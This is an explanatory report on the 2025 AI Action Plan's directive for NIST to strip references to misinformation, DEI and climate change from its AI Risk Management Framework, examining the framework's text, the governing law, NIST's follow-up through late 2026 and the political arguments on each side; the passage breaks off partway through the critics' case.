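# The 2025 AI Action Plan's directive to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

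## What the framework is and how the directive came about

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce with no regulatory powers, published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. On July 23, 2025, the second Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan. The directive is a sentence in the plan that tells NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which refers to policies intended to widen representation and fair treatment in organisations. Supporters and critics disagree about what the directive would change and whether it reversed earlier US policy, and much of that disagreement depends on who asked for the framework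 and when.

### The law behind the framework

NIST's work on AI policy began in Trump's first term. A February 2019 executive order required the agency to plan the federal government's part in developing technical standards for AI, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. Congress added the job of writing a risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, nineteen days before Trump's first term ended. The Act was part of that year's defence authorisation bill. Trump vetoed the bill over other provisions, and Congress overrode the veto.

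The relevant section of the U.S. Code gave NIST's director two years to work with other public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", which the director must also "periodically update". The framework has to set out common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including explainability, safety, privacy, security, fairness, bias and ethics. A separate clause has NIST support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. Misinformation, DEI and climate change do not appear in the section. Even if NIST deleted every reference to DEI, the framework would still have to define fairness and bias.

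NIST drafted the framework over 18 months, all during Joe Biden's presidency. It issued a request for information, then a concept paper and two drafts, and held three public workshops. By NIST's count, the drafts drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. At the launch, Don Graves, Biden's deputy commerce secretary, said the framework should advance "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all". NIST says the framework also reflects the principles of a December 2020 Trump order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies.

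The AI RMF cannot have been a product of Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, which he issued on October 30, 2023, nine months after the framework was published. Michigan Public (2025), reporting the directive on the day of its release, described its targets as "Biden-era" guidelines. The framework was drafted and published under Biden, but the mandate for it predates his presidency.

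### What the framework asks of its users

In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), risk means the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Those consequences can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. The first half of the document names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- Valid and reliable: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it under the conditions of expected use.
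- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people can learn how developers built it and who answers for its results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it.
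- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers look for discrimination and for systematic errors that hurt people, and reduce them.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and the lost accuracy can affect decisions about fairness. The framework offers no formula for settling such conflicts. NIST says the right balance depends on the values at play in each setting, and that an organisation should be open about how it resolves them.

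The second half, called the Core, turns these aims into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it may affect. Measure assesses and tracks the risks with tests and metrics, and manage prioritises and acts on them. Each function has numbered outcomes, and one under govern is that the organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. Some of the passages that the directive affects are outcomes, so a revision could change the practices NIST recommends as well as the framework's introductory text.

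The framework is not binding. NIST tells users that the Core is not a checklist and that they may pick the parts that suit their resources. The agency does not set how much risk an organisation should accept. Even its firmest advice, to halt development or deployment safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, can be ignored without penalty. Changing the text would not by itself alter any company's legal duties. It would have its effect through the organisations that choose to follow the framework, some of which had publicly committed to using or promoting it by the day of its release.

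NIST expected to revise the framework, which it called a "living document". It set up a numbering system for major and minor versions and planned a review with formal outside input no later than 2028. A new edition in 2025 or 2026 would therefore not be irregular. Neither the Act nor NIST's schedule provides for the White House to choose subjects for removal, though neither forbids it.

### The run-up in 2025

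In Order 14110, Biden told NIST to write guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), secure software and synthetic content, and to make testing environments available. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The AI RMF stayed in place because its authority came from the 2020 Act.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It called for an action plan to sustain American dominance in AI and a review of agency actions under Order 14110 that might conflict with the new policy. The review could cover the Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 companion to the AI RMF that NIST (2025) described as partly a response to Biden's order. By its terms, the review did not cover the AI RMF itself, which predated Biden's order. The directive to revise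 the AI RMF came six months later.

To prepare the plan, the White House asked the public which policies would strengthen the country's position in AI and which requirements were holding companies back. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

The administration's priorities were already changing other parts of NIST's AI work. NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up under Biden to test advanced AI models and ran a consortium of companies, universities and other outside partners. Members joined by signing a cooperative research agreement. NIST's original call for members listed "responsible AI" among the kinds of expertise it wanted, alongside subjects such as AI metrology, the science of measuring AI systems. NIST changed the agreement in March 2025. On April 11,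 Emma Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's instruction to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. Whitford added that tensions between science and politics were not new at NIST, despite its reputation as an apolitical agency.

On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", MeriTalk reported. The new centre was to concentrate on what the statement called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to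 Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

CAISI remained inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month, and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The directive appeared seven weeks after Lutnick's complaint about censorship, under a heading on the same theme.

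### The directive and its legal form

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House grouped its proposals into three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The directive is in the innovation pillar, under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". Under it, the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

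Two other items share the heading. One would limit federal contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to developers whose products are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The other has CAISI study advanced Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Alongside these items, the directive seems to be part of a policy on the political content of AI outputs, although the AI RMF is a guide for organisations and contains no rules about what a chatbot may say. Climate change fits the heading least well. The passage introducing the three items covers free speech and "social engineering agendas" but not climate. Climate comes up in the plan's general introduction, where the administration promises to reject "radical climate dogma" as it builds energy infrastructure for AI.

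The White House set no deadline for the changes and offered no replacement text. The footnote cites only AI RMF 1.0, so the directive does not expressly cover the Generative AI Profile or the Playbook, NIST's online collection of suggested actions. The drafters also did not explain whether "references" means particular words or any passage on the subject. The distinction matters most for misinformation, a term the AI RMF does not specifically mention, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

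The directive is legally weak. The White House listed it under "Recommended Policy Actions", the label it used for proposals throughout the plan. Three senior officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They said the plan's purpose was to set out "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, called the contents "nonbinding policy goals".

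The plan carries more practical weight than that suggests. NIST is part of a department whose secretary answers to the president, and the same introduction refers to "near-term execution by the Federal government". NIST lists the plan among its mandates, under "Executive Orders and Directions", and describes itself as "named in a large number of recommended policy actions", including the work on free speech and American values. The entry does not mention misinformation, DEI or climate change. NIST confirms on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that a revised version is in progress.

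The same day, Trump issued a binding order on a related subject, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he described DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI outputs, and told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office had 120 days to issue guidance on applying them. Like the plan's procurement item, the order governs what the government buys. It gives NIST no instructions about the AI RMF.

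## What the framework says about misinformation, DEI and climate change

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate", and it uses the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" twice. Deleting that phrase would change very little. A larger revision would have to treat passages on the make-up of teams, fairness or the environment as references to the directive's subjects.

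### A search of the text

These counts cover the framework's running text, including the executive summary and appendices but not the words inside figures.

| Term | Count | Main passages |
|---|---|---|
| misinformation, disinformation | 0 | none |
| climate | 0 | none |
| "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" | 2 | GOVERN 3 (page 23); a list of experts in Appendix A (page 35) |
| diversity | 7 | audience (page 9); GOVERN 3 and 3.1 (page 23); MAP 1.2 (page 26) |
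| diverse | 9 | audience (pages 9–10); introduction to the Core (page 20); GOVERN 3.1 (page 23) |
| equity | 4 | social trade-offs (page 10); fairness (page 17); the two uses of the full phrase |
| inclusion | 2 | only in the full phrase |
| accessibility | 2 | only in the full phrase |
| environment, environmental | 15 | executive summary (pages 1–2); definition of safety (page 14); MEASURE 2.12 (page 30) |
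| planet | 8 | executive summary (page 1); MAP 1.1 (page 26); Appendix B (page 39) |
| sustainability | 4 | executive summary (pages 1–2); MEASURE 2.12 (page 30) |

The framework mentions neither misinformation nor disinformation, as CSET noted. It also does not use "information integrity", the term NIST later adopted for the subject. The closest material is a passage on accuracy, which NIST defines, in wording taken from an international standard, as how close a system's results are to true values. That passage treats a false output as a technical error. Removing the passage would be hard to reconcile with the "truth-seeking" principle in the order Trump signed the day the plan was released.

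Word counts are a rough guide to content. One of the four uses of "sustainability" refers to the survival of the organisation that runs an AI system, and three of the 15 uses of "environment" just mean surroundings. On page 24, "a diverse set of actors" means many kinds of participant. A search for "equity" as a whole word misses the executive summary's two warnings about "inequitable" outcomes.

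A search also cannot show how organisations use a passage. One company may have based hiring rules on GOVERN 3 while another ignored it, and the framework permits both. Evidence of how it is used would have to come from internal policies, audits and contracts.

NIST's own PDF is the better source for repeating the search, because the unofficial plain-text copy in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, omits the executive summary and the appendices. That copy contains the full DEI phrase only once.

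### Diversity as a staffing policy

GOVERN 3 is the most exposed passage. It is one of 19 categories in the Core, and in it NIST recommends that "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized" throughout the management of AI risks. The category has two subcategories:

- GOVERN 3.1 recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. Its examples are diversity of "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds".
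- GOVERN 3.2 recommends policies that define people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. It does not mention diversity.

Of the five examples in GOVERN 3.1, only "demographics" clearly concerns DEI, though "backgrounds" could too. A team with a doctor, a statistician and a lawyer would be diverse in discipline and expertise whatever its members' race or sex.

MAP 1.2 says that the people who study a system's setting should reflect "demographic diversity" and broad expertise, and that the organisation should document their participation. Appendix A lists DEI experts among the people who may help design a system, alongside data scientists, engineers and product managers.

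NIST justifies this advice as a way to find risks, not as a remedy for past discrimination in hiring. It argues that members of diverse teams share their assumptions about a technology more openly, which creates chances to notice problems. NIST cites no study for this claim in the framework, so readers cannot tell how much of the expected benefit comes from mixing demographic groups and how much from mixing disciplines.

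### Harmful bias as a property of AI systems

Harmful bias shows up in how a system treats people, and the make-up of the team that built the system does not determine whether it is biased. A bank's credit model could wrongly reject applicants from one group even if a demographically mixed team built it, or avoid that error even if the team was uniform.

In the section on fairness, NIST divides bias into three categories:

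- Systemic bias can be present in datasets, in an organisation's norms and practices, and in the wider society that uses AI.
- Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that do not represent the population.
- Human-cognitive bias concerns how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information.

NIST says the three categories of AI bias it identifies (systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive) can all occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. It also warns that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups is not necessarily fair, since it may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. MEASURE 2.11, in the framework's Core, calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

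The directive does not say whether any of this must be removed. It does not mention bias, fairness or discrimination, and it capitalises "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" like the name of a programme, which favours a reading limited to staffing. But the framework uses some of the same vocabulary, which supports a broader reading. Its fairness section begins by saying that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity", and its executive summary says responsible AI should produce technology that is "equitable and accountable".

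Trump's same-day order on "woke AI" adds to the doubt about what the directive means by DEI, because it shows that the administration applied the term to AI outputs as well as to hiring and training. The directive does not define DEI, so an official who followed the order's usage could class a test for unequal results between groups as DEI. Another could class the same test as ordinary quality control, since a model that fails for part of the population is less accurate.

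### The environmental passages

In MEASURE 2.12, NIST recommends that organisations assess and document the "environmental impact and sustainability" of training and managing AI models. It does not limit energy use or ask anyone to reduce it. The words "carbon", "emissions" and "greenhouse" do not appear in the framework.

The other environmental passages are mostly lists and definitions. The executive summary lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and calls sustainability a core concept of responsible AI. MAP 1.1 includes the planet in a similar list of things AI could affect. Appendix B comes closest to the climate debate, with an item on how the computing used to develop AI affects the "environment and planet".

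It is debatable whether these refer to climate change. Computing affects the climate when its electricity comes from fossil fuels, but a data centre can also use scarce water or pollute the air nearby. An organisation could follow MEASURE 2.12 by documenting only its water use. On climate, the directive's wording is further from the text NIST would have to change than it is on misinformation or DEI.

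### The Generative AI Profile

Misinformation and carbon emissions do appear in a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with a subtitle on generative AI. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of privacy and cyberattacks. Three others relate to the directive: information integrity, environmental impacts, and "harmful bias or homogenization", where homogenization means outputs that are too uniform.

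In its discussion of information integrity, NIST describes misinformation as the unintentional production or spread of false or misleading content, and disinformation as content meant to deceive or cause harm. As an example of the damage, it cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. NIST takes its definition of information integrity from a 2022 research roadmap published by the Biden White House.

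The word "misinformation" appears five times in the Profile, including three times in suggested actions. One action is to identify harms such as misinformation and deepfakes and rank them by likelihood and impact. Another is to adopt tools that check digital signatures and look for patterns associated with misinformation. The third is to examine a system's output for several kinds of content, including potential misinformation.

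Much of the advice on information integrity concerns provenance, meaning records of where content came from and how it has changed. Keeping such records does not require anyone to judge whether a statement is true. But NIST also suggests filters to prevent a system from generating content that is "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent". This suggestion comes closest to the free-speech concern in the directive's heading, since someone has to decide what counts as false. A search for the word "misinformation" would miss it.

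The environmental section is more specific than anything in the AI RMF. NIST cites estimates that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York, and says there is no agreed method for estimating generative AI's environmental impact. The Profile lists four actions under MEASURE 2.12, including measuring or estimating energy and water use and checking that carbon capture or offset programmes work. The word "climate" does not appear here either.

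On bias, NIST acknowledges that people can disagree about when a difference between groups counts as harm, because they compare the result with different baselines. It says it chose examples in which an AI system leaves someone worse off than they would be without AI. One example fits that test poorly. NIST notes that image generators show too few women, members of racial minorities or people with disabilities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges, but it is not obvious who is worse off as a result. Correcting such images is also the kind of change that a reader could most easily call DEI.

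Read literally, the directive does not cover the Profile, which has its own publication number. The notice on NIST's online resource centre also describes the task as revising the "NIST AI RMF (1.0)".

There is still an argument for including the Profile. NIST gives one generation number to the AI RMF "and its companion documents" in the framework's note on versions, which suggests that it sees them as a set. The Profile also reprints many of the framework's subcategories word for word, including MEASURE 2.12. If NIST rewrote or removed one of these in the framework, the Profile would still contain advice on a recommendation that no longer existed in that form. NIST would then have a practical reason to edit the Profile, even without being told to.

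### Three readings, applied to two passages

GOVERN 3 and MEASURE 2.12 show how much depends on the reading NIST adopts.

If NIST deleted only the words the directive names, it would cut "diversity, equity, inclusion" from GOVERN 3 and leave a recommendation to prioritise workforce accessibility processes, because the directive does not mention accessibility. The only other passage affected would be the list of experts in Appendix A. GOVERN 3.1 would keep its reference to a diverse team, and MEASURE 2.12 would not change. If NIST instead removed "diversity" and "equity" wherever they occur, it would have to edit nine places, including a remark about the "breadth and diversity of input" from interested parties, which has little to do with DEI.

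If NIST deleted the ideas, it would remove GOVERN 3 and either remove GOVERN 3.1 or reduce it to a recommendation for a team with varied disciplines and expertise. GOVERN 3.2 would need a new place in the framework because it covers human oversight of AI, which is not one of the three subjects. MEASURE 2.12 would stay only if NIST decided that environmental impact is a wider subject than climate change. Even without it, the environment would still appear in the framework's definition of safety, which NIST takes from an international standard and which says that a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment".

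The Profile, a companion to the framework, adds almost nothing under GOVERN 3 that NIST could delete. It lists no actions under GOVERN 3.1, and the five under GOVERN 3.2 deal with matters such as independent evaluation and user feedback. Its advice on diverse teams appears under MAP 1.2 and in a passage on red-teaming (probing a system for flaws). MEASURE 2.12 would lose more; only one of its four actions, on the safety of physical surroundings, is clearly separate from environmental footprint. But all four would stay if NIST deleted only the named words, because none contains "climate".

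The instruction on misinformation would change nothing unless it also covered the framework's companion documents. This is weak evidence that the drafters had NIST's wider AI guidance in mind when they named the AI RMF, because they may instead have listed subjects they disliked without checking whether the framework mentioned them. The plan does not explain which is the case.

### What the 2020 Act requires NIST to keep

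The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act requires the framework to define fairness and bias. Congress called for a risk framework again in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to NIST's list of its mandates. A White House policy plan cannot repeal either law, so under any of these readings, NIST could not lawfully drop fairness and bias from the framework altogether.

The Act's section on the framework does not require advice on who sits on an AI team or how much energy a model uses. NIST chose to include the passages on these subjects (GOVERN 3, MAP 1.2 and MEASURE 2.12) and could remove them without breaching its duty to define fairness and bias. The same is true of the Profile's material on misinformation.

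MEASURE 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, is an intermediate case. The Act's clause on standards for bias testing does not require NIST to keep it, because NIST could meet that duty through other publications. It would be strange for a guide to risk to define bias but never recommend measuring it, though the Act does not expressly rule this out.

The Act's requirement to define bias also leaves NIST considerable discretion. It does not prescribe the phrase "harmful bias", the three categories or any comparison between demographic groups. NIST could keep computational and statistical bias, delete systemic bias, and still have a definition of bias. The word would remain in the framework, but organisations would have fewer kinds of bias to look for.

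## What NIST has done since July 2025

NIST has taken on the directive and says it is revising the AI RMF. As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the AI Action Plan's release, the agency does not appear to have published a draft, asked for comments or announced a date. Version 1.0 is still current, with its 2023 wording unchanged.

### The notice on version 1.0

On August 24, 2026, the copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) in the agency's online resource centre opened with the notice "A revised version is in progress." The directive was the only specific reason NIST gave for the revision.

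NIST also did not say whether it would change anything else. It could make the deletions during the full review it had planned by 2028, or before it.

The online executive summary below the notice still had its 2023 wording, including the references to the environment and to "equitable" technology.

Similar notices appeared elsewhere on NIST's website. In June, NIST said on its main page for the framework that version 1.0 "is being revised", without mentioning the plan. In July, the notice above the Roadmap, a companion document about future research and guidance, had the same wording as the resource centre's. NIST does not say in any of these notices when the work began or will end.

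### The March 2026 slides

NIST gave slightly more detail to its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In slides dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) reported that more than 25 of the plan's more than 90 actions name the agency.

One slide quotes ten of these actions, including the directive. Later slides match eight of them to work that NIST had started or planned. The other two are the directive and an instruction to convene the NIST AI Consortium, the agency's group of outside partners. NIST put both under "Looking Ahead", near the end of the presentation.

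The entry for the framework consists of the words "Revised NIST AI RMF". NIST explained the other tasks in more detail. For a security standard for AI data centres, it planned a workshop, a study of the gaps in existing standards and a draft baseline. For a benchmark to help forensic examiners detect deepfakes, it planned to start a working group in January or February 2026, with a first test kit due in September.

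These slides are good evidence that NIST regarded the revision as unfinished in March, but weaker evidence that it had no plan for the work, since staff may have told the committee more than they wrote down. The slides end with three questions for the committee, about engaging outside groups, subjects NIST had overlooked and recruiting researchers, but none about how to carry out the directive.

NIST listed the revised framework under a heading for resources meant "to advance Administration priorities in high-priority domains". In the 2023 text, NIST had said that updates would follow changes in technology, international standards and users' experience. A revision could serve all of these purposes, but the slides present this one as part of the administration's programme.

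### A new profile based on the 2023 text

On April 7, eleven days after the date on the slides, NIST began another document that depends on the existing framework. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile that applies the AI RMF to critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. The profile will suggest practices to infrastructure operators that use AI and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

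Sheh and Stanley said the profile would address the characteristics of trustworthy AI "as defined in the NIST AI RMF", and linked to the 2023 document. They did not mention that NIST was revising it, but they said the profile should fit with "existing and upcoming guidance documents", which could include a new edition of the framework.

The note's examples include monitoring systems that resist attempts to deceive them, robots with fail-safe controls, and simulations that help keep data centres running in an emergency without overloading local utilities. None concerns misinformation, DEI or climate change. The note does not mention bias or fairness, although fairness is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A narrow revision of the AI RMF would probably make little difference to this profile, but if NIST rewrote the fairness characteristic, the profile would have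 to use either the old version or the new one.

The concept note has no timetable, but it mentions seminars, working sessions and possible requests for information as ways for outsiders to take part. On the note's project page, NIST also invited people to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. NIST does not appear to have offered anything similar for the revision of the AI RMF.

### The position in December 2026

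NIST has also announced no changes to the Playbook or the Generative AI Profile. In June 2026 it listed both on its main framework page and still described the Profile as the document it released in July 2024. NIST would normally revise a numbered publication like the Profile by issuing a new version, but it could edit the online Playbook without announcing it. Ruling that out would require comparing saved copies.

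NIST has continued to publish other work on AI and risk since July 2025, so its silence on the framework does not reflect a general halt. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is draft guidance on securing AI systems, defending against AI-assisted attacks and using AI for defence. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) describes NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests of AI systems.

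Two other publications are closer comparisons. The plan also prompted NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on how organisations handle AI failures and attacks. NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) concerns a new edition of a guide to technology risk, which NIST published as a full draft with about six and a half weeks for public comment.

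| Work | First published | Public input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | December 16, 2025 (draft) | comments until January 30, 2026 | Megas and colleagues |
| Critical infrastructure profile | April 7, 2026 (concept note) | mailing list and planned discussions | Sheh and Stanley |
| TEVV-Athlon evaluation framework | by August 10, 2026 (draft) | comments until October 6 | ANSI |
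| Revised guide to technology risk | October 22, 2026 (draft) | comments until December 7 | NIST |
| Report on AI incidents | November 2, 2026 | workshop on May 14 | NIST |
| Revised AI RMF | no public draft found | none announced | NIST |

A slow process is not unusual at NIST. The agency closed comments on its cybersecurity profile in January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". People outside the agency could read and criticise that draft from the start, but they have not seen a revised AI RMF.

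NIST has given no reason for the delay in its public notices. Staff may be working on a revision that goes well beyond the directive, they may have finished a draft that is awaiting approval, or the task may have a low priority. Determining the reason would require internal drafts, correspondence or testimony from officials. Deleting the DEI phrase from the two places where it occurs would take very little time, so the delay is some evidence that NIST is either making broader changes or not working as quickly as it can.

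### Reports of a "version 1.1"

NIST was still presenting version 1.0 of the framework as the current text in August 2026, but some websites describe a new edition as if NIST had already published it. The web page *NIST AI RMF*, for example, refers to the four functions of "NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.1". The name is plausible because NIST's numbering system allows for minor versions.

The commercial guide *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (March 2026) acknowledges that, despite its title, version 1.1 has not appeared "as a single published document". It correctly reports that the plan told NIST to revise the framework. It also says the four core functions "remain intact", which is true of version 1.0, but nobody outside NIST can confirm it for a revision that the agency has not released.

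Another page, *Nist Ai Risk Management Framework Update December 2025*, describes a financial technology company that spent $450,000 following the original framework. Regulators then supposedly asked the company for documents that a December 2025 update required. NIST's record contains no such update. The story also treats a voluntary framework as binding, although a regulator could choose to refer to it. The page may have confused the update with the draft cybersecurity profile that NIST published in December 2025, but that profile builds on a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework.

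Other specialists have kept working from the original version. Schlenoff's keynote slides for an ANSI conference include a timeline to February 2026 that lists AI RMF 1.0 and the Generative AI Profile but no update from December 2025. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared a separate set of AI controls with 72 items in the framework and last checked the comparison on November 10, 2026. These are minor sources, and Schlenoff and Saxton could have missed a new release, but both sources are consistent with what NIST says about its own document.

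### The "super intelligence" order

A second White House instruction about wording produced visible results much faster. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

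The next day, NIST changed the title of its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. On the page for its main AI research programme, it said it was updating its communications "as directed". By November 24, NIST was calling its AI testing centre CAISSI instead of CAISI in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

New documents also use the term. On November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, and referred throughout to "SI systems". The 2025 edition was numbered NIST AI 100-2. The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is numbered SP 2400-102, though its keywords still include "artificial intelligence". The AI RMF is in the older series, as NIST AI 100-1, so a revised edition might get a new number too, but NIST has not said whether it will.

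The changes have been uneven. One heading on the research programme's page reads "Using AI to Enhance Productivity", and the sentence below it begins "Using SI". NIST has also applied the new term to events from before the order, including the May workshop on AI incidents.

The framework has kept its name so far. The renamed topic page still has a menu entry for the "AI Risk Management Framework", and in mid-November NIST still gave the "NIST AI RMF Team" as a contact. The 2020 Act calls for a framework for "artificial intelligence systems", and an executive order cannot amend that law.

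The order was easier to carry out because it specified the replacement term, so web editors could change a heading without deciding what NIST's advice should be. Political attention may also have helped. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin brought up the new term when a reporter said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights.

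The directive leaves NIST to decide which passages to change and how to replace them. NIST developed version 1.0 through public consultation, so it would be changing advice that outside organisations helped shape. If it followed its usual practice, it would publish a draft and read the responses before finishing the revision.

NIST has mostly applied the order to web pages and new documents, which limits the comparison. It left "Artificial Intelligence" in the title of the cybersecurity draft from December 2025, even though the web page that hosts the draft now says "SI". The agency seems not to change the wording of a published document until it issues a new version, so the unchanged text of AI RMF 1.0 is poor evidence that NIST is resisting the directive.

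## The arguments for and against, and whether policy was reversed

Supporters of the directive say it will return a technical agency to neutral science. Critics fear that organisations will lose advice on discrimination and false content, and that the White House is steering work that belongs to specialists. NIST has not published the revision, so neither side can show that it will make any AI system better or worse.

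### The supporters' case

Kratsios defended the directive before a House science subcommittee on January 14, 2026. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, asked how the changes to the framework would keep government guidance neutral. In the record Lima-Strong (2026) published in *Transcript*, Kratsios replied that NIST should focus on "advanced scientific metrology". He said that putting political rhetoric into its work "devalues and corrupts" what the agency does in other fields, and that he hoped to "depoliticize NIST as much as possible". He did not identify any passage of the framework as political.

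Babin's question misdescribed the directive. He said the plan recommends that NIST revise the framework "to remove bias and discrimination", but those words do not appear in the directive. Kratsios answered that one of the recommendations "was to do just that". Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* paired Kratsios's answer with the plan's wording and left out Babin's version.

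The exchange could mean that the White House wants NIST to cut its advice on harmful bias. But Babin may have meant that the framework itself is biased, which fits the rest of his question better. Kratsios was answering aloud and no one read him the text, so his reply is weak evidence for either interpretation.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a harsher case on March 5, at the confirmation hearing of Arvind Raman, Trump's nominee to run NIST. In prepared remarks, included in the committee's *Sen. Cruz* press release, he blamed the Biden administration for diverting NIST from its scientific mission. He said the framework "focused on left-wing social engineering and speech codes" and had damaged the agency's reputation for impartiality.

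The text of version 1.0 gives this description little support. "Social engineering" could refer to GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, but that is one of 19 categories. The document contains no speech code. The closest thing is the suggestion in the Generative AI Profile, a separate publication, that developers filter out false content.

Cruz's point about reputation is stronger. People follow a voluntary guide only if they trust its publisher, and a company whose managers think GOVERN 3 is partisan may ignore the sound advice in the rest of the framework. Deleting a few phrases could win more users with little technical loss. But Cruz did not name any organisation that had rejected the framework for this reason. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told Raman in a written question that industry and academic leaders had "lauded" the framework, but he named none either.

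Raman accepted Cruz's account of the problem. Zhang (2026), in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*, reported that Raman committed, at Cruz's request, to ensuring that NIST was not "an engine for divisive left-wing ideology". Nextgov/FCW's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026) attributed nearly the same words to Raman. If Zhang's more detailed account is right, the phrase was Cruz's and Raman only agreed to it.

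Raman said more about the revision in his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026). He twice gave "the re-released AI Risk Management Framework" as a key example of the guidance NIST should provide, so he evidently expected the framework to survive. But when Hickenlooper asked how he would gather feedback on an update, Raman said only that NIST's work would "help solidify American dominance in AI innovation". The Senate confirmed him on May 18, and he took office on June 30, according to NIST (2026).

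Support from outside government is harder to tie to the directive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan "pro-innovation" in the title of its response. The plan contains more than 90 actions, so this general approval does not show that the institute supported the directive.

### Lost guidance on discrimination and false content

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made this objection most fully, though it was addressing the whole plan and the "woke AI" order and did not mention NIST. EFF (2025) argued that models learn discriminatory patterns from their training data and that efforts to correct these patterns make models more accurate. In one of its examples, more than 90 percent of the judges in AI-generated images were men, although women make up 34 percent of real judges.

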